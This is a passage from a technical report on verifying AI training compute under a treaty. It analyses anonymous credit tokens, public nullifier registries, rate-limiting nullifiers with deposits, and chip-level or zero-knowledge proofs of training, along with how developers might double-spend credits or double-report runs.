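| First derivative | k′, 100,000 credits spent | 400,000 credits, nullifier k″ |
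| Second derivative | k″, 100,000 credits spent | 300,000 credits, nullifier k‴ |

### Why reuse shows and the owner doesn't

A copy of A's original token contains the same nullifier, k. A can't replace k, because the issuer's signature covers it and A can't make a valid signature for a different nullifier. Any second attempt to spend the token therefore reveals k, which is already on the list. The refusal shows only that the token has already been spent, without exposing A's name.

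The issuer can't trace k back to A because K could hide any nullifier. For every possible k, exactly one value of r gives the same K. The disguised signature doesn't help the issuer either, since A multiplies the original signature by fresh random numbers for each payment. For the same reasons, the issuer can't tell that the three payments in the table came from one developer. As with Chaum's coins, this privacy holds however much computing power the issuer has. Protection against forgery is weaker, since a large quantum computer could break it.

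The issuer still sees the amount, time and network address of each payment, and sometimes the amount alone identifies the payer. A can hide its address by paying through a relay and avoid spending a token just after receiving it.

If the issuer gave every developer a different label, it could also use the label to trace all of A's payments, because change carries the same label as the original token. For full unlinkability, Schlesinger and Katz require services to use one label for everyone in the same period or programme. Developers can easily check a label such as "2027", but A should be suspicious of a random-looking one until it has confirmed that B and C have the same label.

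### Cost and readiness

A token consists of six 32-byte values, or 192 bytes. The draft's formula for the size of A's proof of spending, 32 × (14 + 4L) bytes, gives 4,544 bytes at L = 32. The formula seems to omit one 32-byte field, since the draft's message layout comes to 4,576 bytes. At L = 32, a token can hold credits for up to about 4.3 × 10^29 FLOP, far more than A needs. Setting L = 21 would cover A's 1,500,000 credits and reduce the proof to 3,136 bytes by the same formula.

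The issuer stores 32 bytes for each spent nullifier, so even 10,000 training payments a year would add only 320,000 bytes. Only a service with far more payments, such as a web service with billions, has to plan for this storage. At L = 32, A multiplies curve points by numbers 283 times to make a payment, and the issuer does so 184 times to check it and prepare the change. An ordinary computer can do either in a fraction of a second.

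The protocol is still a draft. Schlesinger and Katz published the first version in August 2025 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body. The second version, from February 2026, was due to expire on 17 August 2026, and the IETF's page for the draft still listed it as an individual submission at that time. A March revision of *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) replaces the proof with a more standard type, which takes 4,514 bytes at L = 32. Google has a beta implementation. According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Google and Cloudflare are exploring the tokens as a way to limit how many requests AI agents make.

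Checking a payment requires the issuer's private key, so cloud provider P can't tell whether A's token is genuine. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) therefore limits the tokens to services where the same operator issues and accepts them. Compute reporting would need a workaround, such as having A pay the issuer directly and show P a signed receipt before the run starts. An experimental version by Schlesinger and Katz lets anyone check the proof, but P would still have to ask the issuer whether the token had already been spent.

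### Two payments at the same moment

The list works only if the issuer checks and updates it in one step. Suppose A sends two payments of 1,000,000 credits from the same token to two of the issuer's servers. Both servers look for k in the list, don't find it, and accept the payment. A also gets change twice because it put a different new nullifier in each payment. It has turned 1,500,000 credits into 2,000,000 credits' worth of permission and two tokens for 500,000 credits each.

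To prevent this, Schlesinger and Katz require the issuer to look up and record the nullifier in a single database transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect. The database should also reject duplicate nullifiers, so that the slower payment fails. If the issuer splits its list across several machines, it should assign each nullifier to a machine based on the nullifier's value. Splitting the list by region would let A spend the same token once in each region.

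An issuer that accepts the same k twice may not notice. If its software treats the list as a set, adding k a second time changes nothing. Schlesinger and Katz therefore recommend keeping an append-only log of every accepted payment, where k would appear twice.

The issuer can also check whether developers have spent more credits in total than it issued. Schoenmakers points out that forged electronic cash has a similar effect, eventually leaving a bank with too little money set aside to honour all the coins that come back. However, honest developers' unused credits can hide a lot of cheating. Suppose A, B and C each receive 1,500,000 credits, or 4,500,000 in total, and B and C each spend 800,000. If A spends its million twice, the total spent is 3,600,000, still below the number issued. If A also spends its two tokens of change, worth 500,000 each, the total reaches 4,600,000, and the issuer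 knows that something is wrong but not who is responsible.

The check against double spending can also affect honest developers. A developer can't use a single token for two runs at once, because it has to get back the unspent credits from the first transaction before it can spend them on another. If it tries anyway, the issuer rejects the second transaction and learns that both came from the same developer. A developer that expects to start several runs together should request several smaller tokens in advance.

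A thief who copies A's token can spend it before A does. A finds out when the issuer refuses A's payment. By then, the thief has both the permission and the change, and the issuer can't tell whether A or the thief was the rightful owner.

### Restored backups and missing nullifiers

Suppose A spends its original token on Monday, the issuer's disk fails on Tuesday, and the issuer restores a backup from Sunday. The list no longer contains k, so if A kept a copy of the old token, it can spend all 1,500,000 credits again. It also still has the change from Monday's spend.

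This fault is hard to spot because the second use of a credit looks exactly like a first use and passes every check. Only records kept outside the restored database can reveal it. After a restoration, the issuer should therefore stop accepting credits until it has compared the list with an independent copy.

*Auditor-Exchange Database Synchronization* describes a design for such a copy in GNU Taler, a payment system that keeps customers anonymous. An outside auditor receives a live copy of the issuer's database but doesn't trust it. A separate program moves new records into a second copy that only the auditor controls. If the issuer deletes or changes a record that should be permanent, the program raises an alert and leaves the second copy unchanged. The second copy can also serve as a backup.

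The auditor's copy may lag slightly, so it could be missing the last few payments before a failure. GNU Taler's *Exchange Operator Manual* recommends several kinds of backup, including synchronous replication, in which the database confirms a payment only once a second machine has stored it. The short wait for the second machine would hardly matter with so few training payments.

GNU Taler's *Auditor Operator Manual* also lists checks that the auditor's software runs on the copied records, such as whether a customer has spent more from a coin than it was worth. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, an auditor couldn't run that check because the balances are hidden, but it could look for repeated nullifiers and compare the totals.

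If every copy of the list is lost, the issuer could rebuild part of it from receipts. P could send the issuer Monday's nullifiers without its customers' names, provided each receipt includes the nullifier and P keeps the receipts for all the runs it hosts. The nullifiers for runs on a developer's own chips would still be missing, because a dishonest developer has no reason to hand over its receipts.

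### Lost change

The connection may fail after the issuer has recorded k but before A receives its new token. A sees only that its payment got no reply. The issuer will refuse any new payment from the old token as already spent, so A has no usable token for its remaining 500,000 credits, which are worth 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Schlesinger and Katz deal with this by requiring both parties to store data. Before A sends a payment, it must save the new nullifier, blinding number and balance. The issuer must keep the signed change so that A can ask for it again. Resending the change should be safe even if a stranger asks for it, because nobody can spend it without the secret numbers that A saved. The issuer may delete old change after a deadline, but it must announce the deadline in advance. A developer that misses the deadline loses its balance.

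A also needs its own backups, but if it restores an old one, it may try to spend a token it has already used. This honest mistake looks to the issuer like attempted double spending, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of fraud.

DigiCash customers could recover unspent coins after a disk crash, whereas Anonymous Credit Tokens have no comparable recovery procedure. DigiCash's software generated all of a customer's random numbers from one secret recovery string. The customer and the bank could use this string to rebuild every coin withdrawn since the last checkpoint, and the bank refunded the unspent ones. The process also revealed to the bank which past payments the customer had made.

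The issuer can also withhold change on purpose. Schlesinger and Meunier treat this as a useful way for a website to cut off an abusive user, and they acknowledge that the user has "no cryptographic recourse". In a compute scheme, withholding change would let the issuer confiscate 500,000 credits without knowing whose they were. A developer would need a way to appeal, with evidence that the issuer had accepted its payment. Schoenmakers describes a similar remedy in DigiCash's system, where the bank signs a statement confirming that a disputed payment went through.

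### Deposits for runs of uncertain size

An issuer can take a deposit based on an estimate and settle it after the run, because Schlesinger and Katz's scheme lets it return part of the deposit along with the change. If A deposits 1,200,000 credits for a run that turns out to need 1,000,000, the issuer adds the unused 200,000 to the 300,000 of change and signs a token for 500,000.

A web request finishes in moments, but A's run takes 29 days. If the issuer doesn't sign the change until the run ends, A can't use its other 300,000 credits until then. The issuer would also break the draft's rule that it record a spend and sign the change in one transaction. An adapted version could mark k as "pending" on the first day to block reuse, then sign the change after measuring the run. A should then keep the deposit in a separate token so that its other credits stay available.

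### Expiry and transfer

Credits for an annual cap should stop working when the year's accounts close. The issuer can enforce this by refusing tokens labelled "2027" after a published date. Change from a partly spent token keeps the original label, so A can't extend the life of its credits by spending a small amount in December.

The issuer can delete a label's nullifiers once it has stopped accepting that label. If it deletes them too early, old tokens become spendable again, and the issuer gets no more warning than after a bad restoration. The list is small, so there is no need to hurry.

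DigiCash replaced its coins about every six months, in stages. Customers first lost the ability to withdraw old coins, then to pay with them, and finally to return them to the bank. A compute scheme that lets developers carry credits over could similarly give them a short period to exchange leftover credits for new ones. To exchange its remaining 300,000 credits, A would have to spend them in a single payment, which would reveal its balance.

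Developers may also want to trade credits. If A sells a token to B by sending a copy, A can still spend the original. B can prevent this by making a payment of zero credits. The payment puts the old token's nullifier on the list, so A can no longer spend the original, and gives B a new token with the same balance and a nullifier that only B knows. If A has already spent the token, the issuer refuses the payment and B learns this immediately.

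B has to make the zero payment itself, because if A made it and passed on the result, A would also know the new nullifier. B should also pay A only after the new token arrives, since A could spend the old token first. The method transfers a whole token, so A can't use it to sell just 200,000 of its 500,000 credits.

### A second report with fresh credits

Even a perfectly kept list of used nullifiers can catch only credits that are spent twice, not a run that is reported twice. If A and B mistakenly both report their joint run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, each spends 1,200,000 credits from its own token. The two nullifiers differ and neither is on the list, so the issuer correctly accepts the credits from both and records the run twice.

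Under a cap, credits are scarce, so the partners would probably notice that they had both spent credits on the same compute. If credits only record use and the issuer hands them out freely, neither partner loses anything and the mistake can go unnoticed. The issuer can't find the mistake by examining the tokens, because a nullifier is a random number that A or B chose before the run began, with no connection to the model, the data or the chips.

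## Using a public registry and penalties for reuse

In the design above, only the issuer can see the list of spent credits. If the issuer loses part of the list or creates extra credits for a favoured company, outsiders can't tell. Publishing the list would let anyone check it. The cryptocurrency Zcash already works this way, and some related systems add a penalty by making anyone who uses a credit twice reveal a secret key. These systems were designed for payments and messaging, so the versions for training compute below are adaptations.

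### How Zcash hides which coin someone spends

Zcash keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers copy and check. Its design comes from *Zerocash* (2014), by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, who begin with a simple version in which every coin is worth one bitcoin:

1. To create a coin, the owner picks a random serial number and a random blinding number. The owner publishes a commitment to the serial number and pays one bitcoin into a common pool. The commitment joins a public list.
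2. To spend the coin, the owner publishes the serial number and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the owner knows a blinding number that turns this serial number into one of the commitments on the list, without showing which one.
3. Everyone else checks the proof and looks for the serial number among those already published. If it is there, they reject the payment.

The serial number is the coin's nullifier. An observer would have to work out the blinding number to know which coin it belongs to.

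Zerocash arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree to keep the proof short. The tree has 64 levels, so it can hold about 1.8 × 10^19 coins.

The tree records which coins exist. A separate set of published nullifiers prevents double spending, according to the Zcash Foundation's *Treestate*, which documents the foundation's own Zcash software. The software can't prevent double spending by deleting spent coins from the tree, because only their owners know which coins those are. Both records therefore keep growing.

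The full version of Zerocash allows coins of any value. A payment cancels old coins and creates new ones, and a proof shows that the values add up without revealing them. The payer can also declare part of the value publicly. Each payment takes up less than a kilobyte, and a computer can check it in under 6 milliseconds.

In this version, a coin's nullifier depends on the recipient's secret key, so the sender can't spend the coin after sending it or recognise it when the recipient spends it. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, a buyer must make an extra payment of zero credits to get the same protection.

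### A public registry for compute credits

In a compute version, the issuer would publish a commitment for A's 1,500,000 credits, with the amount visible and the owner hidden. To use 1,000,000 of them for its base run, A would publish that amount, the old entry's nullifier, a commitment to a new entry for the remaining credits, and a proof that the old entry is in the tree and the new one holds exactly 500,000 credits.

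A creates its own change, so the issuer can't withhold it. If the connection fails, A can check the registry to see whether the payment went through. An issuer that restores an old backup can't lose a nullifier unnoticed, because other people have copies of the list.

Anyone could also add up the credits issued and the credits used. In Zerocash, a bitcoin payment backs each new coin, but nothing similar backs a compute credit. The registry should therefore accept new credits only with the issuer's signature, and publish their amounts so that the public can compare the total with the treaty's cap. The proofs also depend on a trusted setup. According to Ben-Sasson and colleagues, a corrupt setup would make the proofs unreliable but would not compromise users' anonymity.

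A drawback of the public registry is that rivals can see the size and date of every reported run, which only the issuer sees in the private design. If A, B and C are the only developers with credits, B can rule out its own entries and know that each remaining one belongs to A or C.

### Crapis and Buterin's credits for AI services

A public list makes it possible to reject a second use of the same credit, but rejection alone doesn't penalize the cheater. *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the same weakness in anonymous messaging. A group can ignore a member who sends too many messages, but it can't remove that member without knowing who it is. The post proposes a rate limiting nullifier (RLN), which reveals the member's private key if the member uses it for two different messages. *Rate Limiting Nullifiers (RLN) Explained* (Lipska, 2026)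 describes how Status Network, a blockchain, uses RLNs to limit free transactions.

Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, apply the idea to AI services in *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026). They want users to be able to pay once and then send many requests that the provider can't link to the payer or to one another. The scheme works as follows:

1. The user picks a secret key, k, and pays a deposit, D, into a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds Hash(k) to a public Merkle tree of members.
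2. Each request uses a numbered ticket, i, starting from 0. The user calculates a = Hash(k, i) and x = Hash(M), where M is the request itself.
3. The user sends M, the nullifier Hash(a), and the pair x and y, where y = k + a·x. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user is a member, calculated these values correctly and has enough money.
4. The server checks the proof and looks up the nullifier in its database of used tickets. If the ticket is new, the server answers the request.
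5. Each ticket reserves the highest price a request could cost, C_max. The server signs a refund for whatever the request didn't use, and the user keeps it for later proofs.

The user has enough money for ticket i if

(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

where R is the total of the user's refunds so far. Suppose the deposit is $100, the maximum price is $1 and every request actually costs $0.20. Without refunds, the user would run out after 100 requests. With a refund of $0.80 each time, ticket 495 is still valid, because 496 ≤ 100 + 396. Ticket 496 isn't, because 497 is more than 496.8. The user can therefore make 496 requests for $99.20, and the last $0.80 is too little to reserve another.

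This condition also stops users from inventing extra tickets. A user who wants more requests than the money covers has to reuse a ticket number, which produces the same value of a and therefore the same nullifier.

### How two uses reveal the key

The equation y = k + a·x describes a straight line, and each use of a ticket reveals one point on it. Real systems use numbers of about 250 bits. In this toy version, numbers wrap around at 101, so 101 counts as 0.

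Suppose A's secret key is k = 42 and the ticket gives a = 17. A uses the ticket for a report whose hash is x = 5. Then y = 42 + 17 × 5 = 127, which wraps around to 26, and A publishes the point (5, 26). If A uses the ticket again for a report with x = 9, then y = 42 + 17 × 9 = 195, which wraps around to 94. A has now published (9, 94) as well, and anyone can find the key:

- a = (94 − 26) / (9 − 5) = 68 / 4 = 17
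- k = 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, which wraps around to 42

One point isn't enough to find the key, because every possible key fits it. For example, k = 1 with a = 5 gives the point (5, 26), and so does k = 6 with a = 4. Points from different tickets don't help either, since each ticket has its own line. If A's next ticket has a = 30 and A uses it for the report with x = 9, the new point is (9, 9). Combining it with (5, 26) gives the wrong key, 22.

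An attacker could still test guesses of the key k against the public value Hash(k). This would be easy with 101 possible keys but is infeasible with 250-bit keys. Privacy here therefore depends on the hash function, whereas the privacy of Anonymous Credit Tokens would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

A key can also leak at its first use if x = 0, because then y = k, as 0xKitetsu, 0xnagu and colleagues (2023) point out in *yAudit Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN) Review*, an audit of RLN software. The RLN developers replied that x is always a hash and will practically never be 0. If a compute scheme used plain report numbers for x, starting from 0, each developer's first report would expose their key.

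Once A's key is public, anyone can hash it and find A's entry in the member tree. *32/RLN-V1*, a draft specification by Challani, Whitehat and colleagues, recommends blanking out that entry to expel the member. If the issuer's files link the entry to a company, the issuer also learns which company cheated. The key also exposes A's honest reports, because anyone can use it to calculate the nullifiers of all A's earlier tickets and find them in the registry.

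### What has to change for training runs

The deposit in Crapis and Buterin's scheme both pays for the service and acts as a penalty. For training compute, these should be separate. The issuer should grant an allowance in credits, and the developer should put down a deposit in money, which it loses if it cheats. The allowance then replaces D in the solvency condition. A's entry in the tree has to fix its allowance, so that A can't claim a larger one in its proofs. According to 0xKitetsu and colleagues, a later version of RLN already does something similar by combining each member's identity with a personal message limit.

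A ticket could cover 100,000 credits, or 10^25 FLOP, which would give A 15 tickets. The base run would take ten and the two derivatives one each. If the base run needed only 960,000 credits, A would get a refund of 40,000. A could use a sixteenth ticket once its refunds reached 100,000.

In the original scheme, the server signs refunds. Here, a verifier would have to sign them after measuring the run, and each refund would raise the limit on A's compute. Refunds also allow a new kind of double counting. Crapis and Buterin's published steps check the signature on each refund and add up the values, but don't check that the refunds are all different. A could enter its 40,000 credits three times and gain another ticket, or lend a copy to B. Crapis and Buterin suggest that the signature might cover a unique request number. A compute scheme should require this, and each proof should show that no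 number appears twice and that every refund came from one of the developer's own tickets.

The message M would be a report about a run, and what counts as cheating depends on its exact content. If A shows an identical report at two data centres, x and y are the same, so the two points coincide and don't reveal the key. Challani and colleagues discard such repeats. Inspectors would have to treat them as suspicious, or the report would have to include the location, so that A couldn't use the same ticket at another site without creating another point. Naming a site could identify its owner, but A could include a commitment to the location and open it only for the inspectors there.

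Honest corrections are more dangerous. Suppose A reports 10^26 FLOP, finds a mistake and uses the same ticket to report 1.1 × 10^26. The two reports have different hashes, so sending both publishes A's key. A's software should save each report before sending it and resend only that exact version. Corrections need a separate procedure that doesn't reuse the ticket.

*Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) proposes a variant in which several parties register as one member with a shared deposit. None of them ever holds the full key, and they can send a message only if all of them take part. If A and B registered this way for the model they train together, neither could report for the partnership without the other. However, each could still report the same run through its own membership.

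### Objections to the proposal

Proving the total of a user's refunds takes more work as the list grows, so Crapis and Buterin offered an alternative in which the server keeps an encrypted running total. The server adds each new refund without seeing the balance, signs the result and returns it to the user. A former Hugging Face engineer pointed out on the forum that the user then sent the same encrypted total back with the next request. The server couldn't read the total but could recognise it, and a short simulation linked every user's requests into a chain. Crapis and Buterin responded by adding a step that re-randomises the encrypted total before each request. The engineer had also warned that the server's signature must remain valid after this change, and ordinary signatures do not. A developer with a few dozen training runs can avoid the problem by using the original list of refunds.

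Several participants worried about users who penalise themselves. Crapis and Buterin let anyone who can show a cheat's key claim the deposit, including the cheat. In an example from the later discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, a deposit covers 100 requests and the provider collects its money after every ten. A user makes nine requests, deliberately uses a ticket twice and tries to claim the deposit before the provider does. If this works, the user gets the nine requests for free. 0xKitetsu and colleagues had found the same weakness in RLN's contracts, which the RLN developers acknowledged without further comment. Users could take back their own deposits through another identity and lose only the fees.

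The remedy is to give whoever reports the cheating only part of the deposit. The original RLN post proposes paying the reporter 33% and destroying the rest. *Off-Chain Micropayments*, a review on the research group Vac's forum, suggests giving 10% to the reporter and the rest to the providers who accepted the reused ticket. That split is risky for AI compute, because a developer with its own data centre could be one of those providers and recover most of its deposit. Destroying the remainder, or paying it to the treaty body, avoids this. Self-reporting would also be less attractive for A than for an anonymous user, since it wouldn't restore A's credits and would still expose its key.

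Other participants asked why the scheme needed a blockchain. One pointed out that OpenAI already sells credits without one. Another suggested a private running account between each user and the provider, but someone replied that this would let the provider link all of a user's requests.

Most of the scheme would work without a blockchain. Challani and colleagues allow a central server to register members, and Crapis and Buterin's server keeps the list of used tickets in its own database. Crapis and Buterin's proposal, as written, therefore doesn't let outsiders check for reuse, and a compute registry would have to publish that list too. *Off-Chain Micropayments* favors a smart contract for the list because its system serves an open market where providers may not trust one another. A treaty has known members and perhaps a few thousand reports a year, so it would be simpler for several states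 to keep signed copies of one log.

### Preventing reuse or punishing it later

| | Issuer's private list | Public registry | Public registry with RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect reuse | The issuer | Anyone | Anyone |
| Effect of reuse | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal, exposed key and lost deposit |
| What outsiders can check | Only what the issuer publishes | Credits issued, credits used and repeated nullifiers | The same, plus proof of who reused a ticket |
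| Who can block an honest report | The issuer | Whoever controls new entries | Whoever controls new entries |

A provider can refuse a reused credit only if its list of used credits is up to date at the moment of payment. *Off-Chain Micropayments* explains that a fast payment network often can't wait for every provider to update its list, so it has to accept some double spending and punish it afterwards. Training runs can wait. A's base run takes 29 days, so an hour's delay for a check would hardly matter. A compute scheme should therefore refuse reused credits before the run starts.

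Penalties are still useful as a backup when the list fails. Inspectors at two sites may be unable to consult the same list, for example because their governments don't share a network. Each would accept A's ticket, but when they later compared records, they could calculate A's key from the two points. *AetherWeave* (2026), a design that helps computers in a network find one another, relies on this kind of comparison. A computer that contacts too many others in one round leaves evidence with two of them that together reveals its key. The paper proves that honest participants keep their deposits, and that in a healthy network rule-breakers are very likely to lose theirs. Surviving records could also help if the issuer restores a backup that is missing A's first use of a ticket. If cloud provider P kept a receipt with the point from that use, A's second use would reveal the key.

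Neither kind of public registry guarantees that an honest report will be recorded. If one organisation controls new entries, it can ignore A's report. Sharing control among several states helps unless a majority of them collude. Making the operators put down their own deposits wouldn't solve this, because a penalty requires proof of wrongdoing. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) notes that such penalties work against participants who sign two conflicting records but not against censorship, which leaves no such proof. A could at least show the public that it had submitted a valid report, but it would have to do this without revealing its name.

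### Would a deposit deter a large developer?

RLN deposits are usually small. *The Cost of RLN Memberships*, a post about the messaging network Waku, proposes $5 for permission to send 100 messages every ten minutes for 180 days. A participant in that discussion says that, as a general rule, an attack must cost more in total than its expected reward. Waku's team said at the time that it didn't intend to take deposits as a penalty, because attackers would already lose the resources they had spent.

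Suppose an extra training run would be worth $2 billion to developer A, and A has an 80% chance of being caught. If A can keep the model either way, the deposit has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter A, because 80% of that is $2 billion. If A can also recover a third of the deposit by reporting itself as soon as someone notices, the required deposit rises to $3.75 billion. At 5% interest, even the $2.5 billion deposit would cost an honest developer $125 million a year, which would keep smaller companies out.

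Because the deposit is fixed, the penalty is also the same however large the offence. 0xKitetsu and colleagues observe that a user who sends a thousand extra messages loses no more than one who sends a single extra message. RLN's developers answered that the system can expel a cheat immediately after the first violation. This works only if someone is comparing reports at the time. If inspectors compare their records once a year, A could use one ticket for several runs and lose no more than if it had used the ticket for two.

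The automatic penalty covers only reused tickets. If A understates the size of a run, it reveals just one point on the line, so someone has to judge the evidence. For such violations, Crapis and Buterin propose an additional deposit that the provider can destroy but never keep, so that it doesn't profit from false accusations. Each case goes on public record. Their post doesn't explain how the contract would find the right deposit, given that the request's nullifier is supposed to hide the sender.

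Losing its anonymity would probably deter A more than losing a deposit. *The Cost of RLN Memberships* notes that a revealed key also reveals the registered identity behind it, which makes a ban possible. Bans are weak in most online systems because a cheat can return under a new name. A would find it much harder to return because there are so few developers at this scale and each needs an allowance from the issuer. A regulator that knew A's name could also cancel its remaining credits, fine it under ordinary law or forbid it to release the model, which would take away much of the $2 billion. For this to work, the issuer has to check who owns each company before registering it and keep the records that link members to their entries.

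## Recognising the same training run when it is reported twice

The nullifiers described so far have no connection to the training run, so they can't stop developers A and B from each reporting their joint run. The registry needs an identifier that comes from the run itself, so that A and B would have to submit the same one.

### What can identify a run

Each training run should have exactly one identifier that no other run shares. Otherwise, the registry will treat a duplicate report as new or reject an honest report of a different run.

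| Source of the identifier | Can one run have two identifiers? | Can two runs share one? |
|---|---|---|
| A random number | Yes, if the reporter picks again | Practically never |
| The finished model's weights | Yes, if the reporter alters one weight slightly | Yes, if the second run repeats the first exactly |
| A training plan published beforehand | Yes, if the reporter publishes two versions | Yes, if the reporter carries out the plan twice |
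| The chips used and the hours they worked | No, if the reporter can't alter the record | No |

A hash of the weights doesn't reliably identify a training run. A could change one weight by a millionth and get a completely different hash for a model that behaves the same, so one run could be counted twice. A could also repeat a run exactly, perhaps to check a result. This uses twice the compute but produces the same weights, so the two runs would be counted as one.

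Chips and hours are a better basis for matching reports because a chip can supply only one chip-hour per hour, whatever it is working on. It is hard, though, to record which chips worked on a run without revealing whose they are. The published designs below solve parts of this problem, but mostly for verifiers who know whom they are inspecting.

### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Many later proposals build on Shavit's 2023 design, which aims to detect secret training runs. It works as follows:

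1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.
2. The firmware hashes the snapshot. It either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
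3. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies a hashed transcript of the run behind it. It later loads the full transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats selected stretches of the training and checks that they lead to the recorded results.

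A model's weights change at every training step and have so many possible values that a snapshot almost always belongs to one moment in one run. Passing off a declared run's record as the record for a second site therefore fails, because the chips there will have logged snapshots of a different model, which won't match the record.

The inspections can be sparse. Shavit assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. For a developer with 100,000 chips and a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year, inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of finding one that took part within 30 days. A's base run is more concentrated, keeping all 100,000 chips busy for 29 days, after which about 94% of them would hold at least one snapshot.

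A could still report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The total would be right, but every part might fall below a reporting threshold. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from random weights generated from a short seed by a known method. The verifier can regenerate those weights, so A can't present a partly trained model as an untrained one.

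Shavit also suggests that the firmware log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. This stops A from inventing a transcript to fit the snapshots, because A doesn't know what they will contain when the hash is logged. The method is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own training data during the run.

The snapshots alone don't identify a run well. A's 100,000 chips would log about 290,000 of them during the base run, all with different hashes. If A and B each cited different snapshots, their reports would have no hashes in common. Inspectors could recognise the run from the transcripts, but the design also gives them a directory of each chip's owner, so the reports wouldn't be anonymous.

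### Why a transcript can be forged

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of checking training by repeating parts of it, which was meant to let a model's owner show that they had done the training. The verifier repeats the steps between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to those recorded. The verifier can't require an exact match, because small differences in how chips round numbers make two repetitions drift apart.

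*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to forge such records that need less computation than earlier forgeries and work across different verification settings. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better theoretical understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

Shavit acknowledges that his problem is harder than the original one, in which the forger is a thief who has the model but not its training record and wants to use less computation than honest training would. A regulator faces a developer that has the true record and, to hide the run, may be willing to use even more computation than it took. Shavit calls a protocol F-hard if making an acceptable false transcript takes at least F computation, and leaves finding a provably secure and efficient protocol as an open problem.

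Even a true record can lead to double counting if it can exist in two versions. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) lists this as an attack called "stochastic spoofing", in which the attacker wants a different proof for the same model. Its protocol removes one way to vary a proof by preventing the prover from choosing the random seed, but the tolerance for rounding leaves another. A could probably make tiny changes to every checkpoint and still pass, and none of the hashes in its second record would match those in the first.

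*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a stricter record. Software running alongside the training takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, adds the fingerprints to a signed chain, and occasionally repeats an update to check it. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version relies on disguised software that runs on the developer's own machines, and it assumes the developer cannot forge or modify that software. That assumption is reasonable for the paper's aim of making research results easier to trust, but risky for a treaty. The record is also designed to show which data went into a model, rather than whether someone has already reported the run.

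### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues remove the tolerance by making training exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in an order that can vary, which changes the rounding. Their design fixes the order, so a repeated step gives identical results and the verifier can compare hashes. A would prove its compute use in four stages:

1. Before training, A publishes a hash that covers the model's design, its initial weights, its dataset and a stated limit, such as 10^26 FLOP.
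2. The auditor picks random samples from the dataset. A runs one training step on them and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the step followed the plan.
3. During the run, A's chips publish Merkle roots of their intermediate results. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, hashes the messages between machines.
4. The auditor picks random steps. A repeats them and proves that the results fit the published roots and the recorded messages.

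Each proof of a step also updates a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ the stated limit

Here f(t) is the FLOP for step t, calculated from the model's design. The auditor learns, without seeing the design, that the run stayed within its limit. Since the total is calculated rather than metered, it covers only the declared run and not other work on the same chips.

The random checks make large understatements risky. If A trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven checks of the training inputs would expose it with 99% probability. If it trained on only 10% more than it declared, the same probability would take 49 checks. A single altered step would probably escape detection, because the auditor checks only a small fraction of the steps.

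Most of this design is untested. The estimated overhead of 2% to 10% comes mainly from fixing the order of additions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the effect of fixing the order on a model with 7 billion parameters running on eight H100 chips, and found that it slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. For a model with 405 billion parameters, proving one full step would take 1,024 chips an estimated seven hours and cost about $14,000, so an auditor would mostly ask for proofs of smaller pieces.

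The riskiest step is proving that backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight, was done correctly. Nobody has yet done this in zero knowledge for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word fragment.

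The protocol has no check against reporting one run twice. A registry could reject an exact copy of a proof, since the hash published before training would be the same. But A could publish two plans that differ only in a harmless detail, such as a version label, and produce a separate set of commitments for each while training once. The auditor could catch this with the network tap, because both sets would have to match the same traffic. To do so, the auditor would need to compare tap records across reports, or approve only one set of commitments for each cluster at a time. Both methods limit anonymity, because an auditor who has installed a tap in A's data centre knows whose report it is.

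Other zero-knowledge "proofs of training" would help even less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation needed to prove a score doesn't depend on the length of the training, which makes the second type attractive but also means it can't show how much compute the training used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a similar proof about a commitment to the released weights, but A could make two commitments to the same weights that look unrelated.

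### Evidence from trusted hardware and network taps

Trusted hardware could record training computation as it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip. When a chip passes on an intermediate result, its secure processor attaches a receipt for the computation that produced it. The receipts trace back to the random weights at the start of training, and adding up the compute they record gives the model's total. The session log described earlier keeps the processors from counting the same work twice.

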